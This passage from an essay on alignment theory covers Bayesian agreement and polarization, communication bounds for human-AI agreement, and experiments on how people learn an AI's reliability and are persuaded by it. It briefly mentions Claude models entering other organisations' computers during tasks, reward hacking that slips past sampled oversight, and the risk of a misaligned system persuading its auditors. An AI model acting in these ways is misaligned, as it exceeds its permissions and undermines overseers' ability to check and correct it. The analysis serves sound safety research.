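They also proved what happens when the premise is only partly true. Let P be the person's distribution and Q the model's. P can always be split into a share δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a share 1 − δ concentrated on events that have probability zero under Q. Suppose that any finite set of observations with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q, and that the shared evidence eventually settles every question. Then, under P, the two distributions merge with probability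 δ. With probability 1 − δ they polarize, meaning that the total variation distance between them approaches its maximum of 1. Any other outcome, such as settling at a moderate distance, has probability zero.

For example, suppose the model assumes that a series of zeros and ones comes from tossing a coin with an unknown bias. The person gives that assumption a 90 percent chance, and gives a 10 percent chance that the symbols strictly alternate. If a symbol ever repeats, the person rules out alternation and agrees exactly with the model from then on. If the symbols always alternate, the person becomes nearly certain of each next symbol, while the model's forecast stays close to 50 percent forever.

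Polarization in this sense isn't always so harmful. The learner in the first section who ruled out a coin's exact bias still learned to forecast the next toss well. A person who only wants to predict the model's next few outputs should worry about excluded patterns that affect those outputs.

### Agreeing about the data but not about what they mean

Even two learners who forecast the data equally well can disagree about what the data show. Suppose two people each give a document a 50 percent chance of being accurate. The first is 90 percent sure that accurate documents are stamped and inaccurate ones are not, and the second is 90 percent sure of the reverse. After they see a stamp on the document, the first gives it a 90 percent chance of being accurate and the second gives it 10 percent. Nielsen and Stewart use an example with this structure to show that a single shared observation can turn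 agreement into strong disagreement.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that more data might not resolve such differences, even if people are nearly certain how to read the signals. The following numbers fit their main example.

Two reviewers run an automated check on a model's answers to find out whether the model is reliable. The first expects the check to pass 70 percent of answers if the model is reliable and 30 percent if it isn't. The second expects 72 and 28 percent. Each is 99 percent sure of these figures to within half a percentage point, and leaves a 1 percent chance that the pass rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, whether or not the model is reliable. Before seeing any results, the first reviewer gives a one-third chance that the model is reliable, and the second gives two-thirds. The check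 then passes exactly 70 percent of answers.

| Answers checked | First reviewer's belief that the model is reliable | Second reviewer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |

After 1,000 answers, a pass rate of 70 percent could still differ from 72 by chance, so both reviewers conclude that the model is reliable. After 20,000, the second reviewer can no longer attribute the difference to chance. The only explanation left is that the check is uninformative, so this reviewer returns to their initial belief about the model. Both reviewers now expect 70 percent of future answers to pass, but they still disagree about the model. In terms of Johnston's features, they agree about how often answers look right but not about whether they are true.

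Even before seeing any data, each reviewer is about 99 percent sure that they will learn the truth and about as sure that the other won't. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, for any model in which two people know how to interpret the signals, adding an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty about that interpretation can make both nearly certain that they will keep disagreeing.

Small uncertainty does not always prevent agreement. In one family of cases, agreement survives if large errors in the expected signal rates are as improbable as under a normal distribution, but fails if they are more likely, as under a Pareto distribution. Beliefs can also stay close for a long time before they separate, as in the table. An overseer who decides after 1,000 answers will therefore find the reviewers in agreement, but that agreement depends on both having read the check correctly.

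Related work suggests that other models have the same problem. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, shows that disagreement can persist among Bayesians who are unsure how biased a public source is and hold different beliefs about that bias. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information can make Bayesians' beliefs diverge on every issue at once.

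A person and a language model have less in common than the two reviewers, who at least see the same data. The model trains on far more text than anyone could read, and people also learn from seeing, acting and talking to each other.

### From forecasting text to forecasting actions

The first premise fits a model that only writes text. Johnston notes that it could fail for a system that runs experiments to produce its text, because the experiments also have effects. During their tasks, the Claude models discussed in the retraining section submitted forms and entered other organisations' computers. An accurate forecast of their final answers would not have included these actions.

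The difference between correlation and causation also matters when an agent acts on the world, and Johnston considers it the main obstacle to extending the argument. People learn mostly by observing, so they may notice that businesses with good reviews usually have satisfied customers, and a model trained on the same data would agree. But an agent told to get good reviews could write them itself, and good reviews would then no longer be evidence of satisfied customers.

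Johnston also asks, but does not answer, when approximate agreement limits how much worse an outcome could be than the person expects. The definition of total variation distance gives part of the answer. If the two distributions are at most d apart, and the best and worst possible results of one output differ by L, then the expected results differ by at most d × L. If d is 0.001 and L is $100, they differ by at most 10 cents.

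But people usually ask for a particular kind of text. If that kind has probability q in the person's distribution, the bound rises to d × L / q. For a kind of text that makes up one in a thousand, the bound is $100, which is no guarantee. The requests that matter most for safety may be for far rarer kinds of text. Johnston, for example, mentions a research programme that hopes to get a model to write a plan for an aligned superintelligence.

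The proposal includes no estimate of d, or of how much shared data would make it small enough. Johnston also doubts whether people make important decisions in a sufficiently Bayesian way. He isn't confident that all these problems have solutions, but thinks the approach is about as likely to succeed as other alignment research.

### How fast people learn what a model can do

People who don't agree with models at first can still learn from experience. Johnston suggests that readers often infer what sort of person wrote a text and use this to predict the text's other features. That habit may mislead them about models, whose abilities don't always occur in the same combinations as a person's.

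In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people infer a model's performance on one question from its answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. The researchers trained a program to predict which answers would change people's estimates, and used it to simulate how people would choose tasks for different models. When mistakes were heavily penalized, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones, because a few good answers led people to trust them with questions they couldn't handle.

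That study covers older models and single observations. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people through ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI gave scripted answers, which fixed its accuracy for each task. After each round, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried beliefs over to tasks where the AI's accuracy was different. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

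Someone who updates half as much as a Bayesian on each observation can take more than twice as long to correct a belief. Suppose a person expects an AI to be right 80 percent of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on ten past observations, but the AI is right only 50 percent of the time. A Bayesian's estimate would fall to 53 percent, on average, after 90 checked answers. Someone who took half of each Bayesian step would need about 1,000 answers to get there. Checking that many at ten a day would take more than three months, roughly the time in which METR found that models' time horizons double. The developer may well have replaced the model by then.

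People may learn faster than their reported estimates suggest. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3 percent of reports didn't change after feedback. When reports did change, the average change was about 95 percent of what Bayesian updating would produce. Reports changed more often when the feedback was more surprising. Some participants may have ignored the evidence, while others may have changed their minds too little to bother moving the slider, and the data can't distinguish these cases. The 95 percent figure leaves out the unchanged reports, so it doesn't measure how fast people typically learn.

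In ordinary use, people often interpret an AI's advice without knowing how reliable it is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this using 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after an AI recommendation. People with extreme beliefs hardly changed them when the AI agreed and changed them considerably when it disagreed, while people with intermediate beliefs made smaller changes. These results describe how people use advice, not whether they get better at predicting it. The accuracy estimates in the 240-person experiment are closer to what Johnston's argument needs, but they concern a single number for each task. A person could learn that number exactly and still not know which of the model's answers will look right but be false.

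## Reaching agreement by exchanging messages

A person and an AI system that disagree despite having learned from the same data could still try to reach agreement by exchanging messages. Some models of alignment depend on this. The system and the people each announce what they expect, learn from the other's messages, and continue until their estimates match. They must reach agreement within the number of messages that people have time to read and answer.

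### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if the two have quite different information. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

The proof is short. In every situation that is still possible given what is common knowledge, the first person's probability for the event must be the same number, q₁, so its average over all these situations is also q₁. By the same reasoning, the second person's average is q₂. With a common prior, the two averages must be equal, so q₁ equals q₂.

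Suppose two people each privately toss the same coin once, and one gets heads and the other tails. If both start out considering every bias equally likely, the first now gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the second gives it a 1/3 chance. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, because 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. Aumann's theorem implies that they will keep revising until they agree, but it does not determine how long this takes.

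People rarely have exact common knowledge. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) bounds how far apart two people's probabilities can be when their common knowledge is approximate.

### How long the conversation takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) found that honest, rational people can reach approximate agreement without an absurdly long conversation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suspected that the length of the conversation might explain why such people disagree. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, then after at most 1/(δε²) messages their estimates differ by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. When ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages, and it doesn't depend on how many states of the world they consider possible.

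The proof tracks the square of an estimate, averaged over the common prior. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob updates his using both her announcement and his own information. The average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two. As long as they differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

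An exact estimate might take many bits to send. Aaronson showed that sending only "high", "medium" or "low" also works, with a bound of the same order on the number of messages. But the constant in that proof is about 3,000, so it guarantees agreement only within about 3 million messages.

Even the smaller bound can far exceed the number of messages needed. Aaronson constructed a problem in which each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size, so taking turns needs nearly 1/ε² messages. A protocol that deliberately blurs some of the information solves the same problem in two messages. The best lower bound Aaronson could prove for all protocols grows only like log(1/ε).

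A less obvious weakness of the guarantee is that the probability 1 − δ comes from the shared prior. Both people expect to agree, but if the real world is in a state that both consider extremely unlikely, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. Its agents also revise their estimates in response to each other much more than real people do. If Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90 percent, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 percent on average.

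### Dropping the common prior

A person and an AI system are unlikely to start from the same prior, so *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as agreement without a shared prior. The model has N agents (people and AI systems) and M tasks, each with D possible states. A task might be to judge whether a system's behaviour is harmless, and a state would then describe everything relevant about one case. Each state has a score between 0 and 1. Every agent has its own prior over the states and some information about which one holds. The agents exchange messages until, on every task, each pair's expected scores are within ε of each other with high probability.

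Nayebi compares this model with earlier ones, including assistance games, debate and two approaches to agreement: Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet's work on priors that almost coincide, and *Tractable Agreement Protocols* by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), covered below. The table gives part of the comparison.

| Framework | Needs a common prior | Allows approximate agreement | Several tasks | More than two agents | Bounds |
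|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | yes | no | no | no | none |
| Aaronson | yes | yes | no | yes | upper and lower |
| Almost common priors | no | no | no | yes | none |
| Assistance games | yes | yes | no | no | upper |
| Iterated amplification | no | yes | no | no | upper |
| Debate | no | no | no | no | upper |
| Collina and colleagues | no | yes | no | yes | upper |
| Nayebi | no | yes | yes | yes | upper and lower |

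Some entries are debatable. Nayebi lists iterated amplification as having an upper bound, though nobody has proved how quickly its learners keep up with each other. The prover-estimator theorem for debate also allows a small share of wrong answers.

Nayebi proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power agree after a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term comes from the messages the agents exchange to find a common prior. In the proof, as long as the agents disagree, at least one of them learns something new about the state from every run of about N messages, and each of the N agents can do so only about D times. Once they share a prior, they follow Aaronson's procedure, which accounts for the second term.

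*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version, simplifies this to D + 1/(ε²δ²) for one task and two agents. If twenty yes-or-no facts describe a case, D is 2^20, or about 1.05 million. With ε and δ at 0.1, the second term adds 10,000, for a total of about 1.06 million messages, roughly 1,000 times Aaronson's figure of 1,000. Ten more facts would raise the total above a billion without changing Aaronson's figure.

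The proof depends on disagreement always leading to an informative message. It is hard to see what that message would be if two agents have the same information and differ only in their priors, like some of the people in the previous section.

### What the bounds support

An upper bound shows how many messages are enough, not how many are necessary. Nayebi's general lower bound is that, for some tasks and priors, any protocol needs a number of bits of order

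MN² log(1/ε).

The lower bound doesn't depend on D. For the example above, leaving out constants (including the powers of N), it is about 3 bits. With 1,000 tasks it is about 3,300 bits, roughly the size of 400 characters of plain text, while the upper bound is about 10 trillion messages. The amount of communication actually needed could be anywhere in between.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The general lower bound supports this only if the number of separate values, M, is enormous, for example as large as the number of states. The bound is proportional to M, so 1,000 values require 1,000 times as many bits as one value, which is hardly prohibitive. Adding people raises the bound faster because every pair has to agree, so doubling the number of people quadruples the bits required.

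A stronger lower bound, of order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), does include D. Here ν measures how far apart the priors are, and is zero if they are identical. In the example, the bound is about 10,500 bits if ν is 0.01 and about a million if ν is 1. But it covers only protocols in which the agents first build a common prior in a particular way, starting from information with a chain-like structure. It also requires that no single bit change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor.

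Nayebi considers that last condition natural because rational agents usually change their minds gradually. But the condition excludes any message that rules a state out completely. For example, a truthful report that a patient is allergic to penicillin eliminates every state in which the patient isn't.

If the two agents' information together settles all twenty facts, each can report everything it knows in at most 20 bits. Both then know the state and its score, so they agree exactly, whatever their priors were. This won't work when some facts remain unknown to both, but it shows that agents can sometimes agree using far fewer than a million bits. Nayebi's lower bounds all show that hard cases exist, but they don't measure how common those cases are.

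### Limited computing power and rare states

No real agent can calculate exact expectations over a huge number of states, so Nayebi also considers agents that can only score individual states and draw random samples from each other's priors. They can still reach agreement, but the guaranteed time grows exponentially with D. Suppose two such agents share a prior, need to agree only to within 0.5, and only half the time, and must look roughly like perfect Bayesians to an outside observer. The bound on the number of steps then has about 19 trillion digits.

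That figure is an upper bound for one way of imitating perfect Bayesians, so it doesn't show that real conversations take nearly that long. Nayebi extends a procedure by Aaronson, who expected that both the procedure and its analysis could be improved considerably.

Nayebi's result on rare states is a lower bound, although it too covers only this sampling method. If two priors differ by ν, the agents may need about 1/ν samples before they can send their first useful message. If they disagree only about a state with a probability of about one in a million, they need about a million samples. The same problem arises for a reward model when a fault appears once in 100,000 outputs.

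Nayebi makes the required communication exponential in D by choosing a prior distance of about e^(−D). When D is 2^20, that is less than 1 in 10^455,000. A state that rare would never come up by chance, so it matters only if something searches for it, as a policy might during training.

Nayebi proves that sampling cases as they ordinarily occur can miss a rare but harmful one. This is narrower than the claim Nayebi infers from it, that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the state space is large. Overseers who know which cases are dangerous can test those directly, and Nayebi recommends this over trying to cover all cases evenly, but it leaves dangers nobody has thought of untested.

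### Agreement based on a track record

Collina and colleagues avoid priors altogether. In their main example, a doctor and a predictive model take turns announcing a probability for each patient until they roughly agree, and then learn the outcome before moving to the next patient. Each has to be calibrated in a specific sense. For example, among the patients for whom the model answered the doctor's 40 percent with 70 percent in a given round, the outcome must occur 70 percent of the time.

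If both meet this condition, their predictions come within ε of each other for a share 1 − δ of patients in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the same bound as Aaronson's. If they exchange only recommended actions, such as which test to order, the bound falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1. A group of n parties needs at most 2n/(ε²δ) rounds. Unlike Aumann's and Aaronson's theorems, this result also shows that the final predictions for those patients have a lower squared error than either party's first ones.

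The number of states no longer matters because the doctor and the model regularly get feedback on actual outcomes, whereas Nayebi's agents only hear from each other. But the doctor and the model need a long track record instead. If both announce probabilities in steps of 10 points, there are 121 possible pairs, and seeing each pair 100 times takes at least 12,100 patients for every round of conversation. The algorithms that Collina and colleagues use rely on a more lenient measure of calibration, so they may need fewer patients. They still need outcomes, so the method is a poor fit for advice that nobody can judge for years.

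Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, but the person has to meet it too. The participants in the previous section who moved their estimates only half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes probably wouldn't meet it.

### Do more overseers help?

When one overseer learns too slowly, there may be a limit to how much it helps to add more and let them learn from each other. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023) found such a limit in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*. In their model, each person receives a new private signal in every period, sees what their neighbours in the network did before, and chooses an action. The speed of learning is how quickly the chance of a wrong action shrinks in the long run.

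Suppose every signal is right 90 percent of the time. If people pooled their signals, their rate of learning would be proportional to their number, so 1,000 people would learn 1,000 times as fast as one. If they see only each other's actions, they learn at most ten times as fast as one person, whatever the shape of the network, so at least 99 percent of the information in their signals is lost.

Learning can't stay fast, because if people's actions became very informative, everyone would copy their neighbours and ignore their own signals. Their actions would then reveal nothing new, and learning would slow down.

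*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) proves that whatever strategies people use, the slowest learner in the network stays below a fixed speed limit. This is because an action that is almost always right can't also reveal much about what the person taking it has seen. When people can see their neighbours' signals as well as their actions, the limit depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood instead of the size of the network.

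This means that a team of reviewers learns much more from sharing evidence than from sharing verdicts. A hundred reviewers who see only each other's "safe" and "unsafe" labels may learn little faster than a handful who share their notes. The result is about long-run speed, but Huang and colleagues also calculated the first ten periods for people arranged in a line, and each did worse than a group of five who pooled their signals.

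### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Aaronson's analysis deliberately ignores whether the agreed estimate is correct. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, show that it can be very inaccurate. In the earlier off-switch example, a person knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and the machine knows which version its code is for. If all combinations are equally likely, each gives a 50 percent chance that the two versions match. They agree before exchanging any messages, and announcing "50 percent" changes nothing, even though they would be certain of the answer if they shared what they knew.

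Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement implies accuracy if the two sides' information has diminishing returns, meaning that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the other. The operating-system example fails this condition because the two pieces are decisive together but neither helps alone. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a related condition that doesn't involve priors. It requires that whenever some model using both sides' information beats a constant guess, a model using only one side's information also beats it, at least slightly. The parties can then match the best combined model of a given type after a small number of rounds. Dangers that arise only from a combination of facts held by different parties violate both conditions.

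The usual measure of agreement can also miss disagreement about disasters. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 billion. With ε at 0.1, they count as agreeing, although one considers the catastrophe 100 million times as likely as the other does. Their paper extends Aaronson's theorem to KL divergence, under which such gaps are large.

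### How fast conversation changes minds

People don't follow any of these protocols, but experiments from 2026 measured how quickly talking to an AI system changes their opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for assigned positions on UK policy. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, while elite competitive debaters raised it by 8 points.

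This speed had little to do with accuracy. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also seemed largely unable to detect false claims. Their sense that a speaker had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were false.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued against whatever each person already believed about a universal basic income. One openly persuasive conversation moved support for a specific proposal by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. The conversation moved supporters against the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents toward it by 0.22. The two groups ended up closer together, but they had moved in opposite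 directions, so the movement can't be evidence of which side was right.

Persuasion also depends on whether the topic comes up. For eight weeks, other participants used a chatbot that argued against their view only when the topic came up naturally. Their support moved by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and 40 percent never encountered the topic. Oversight is closer to the single open conversation, because a reviewer who asks a system to justify its work has already raised the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a misaligned system could persuade the people who audit it.

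These changes of opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 13 points to 2. This fading offers little protection if a reviewer approves a system on the day of the conversation. When the AI was limited to messages of human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it, but it still moved opinions by nearly 10 points.
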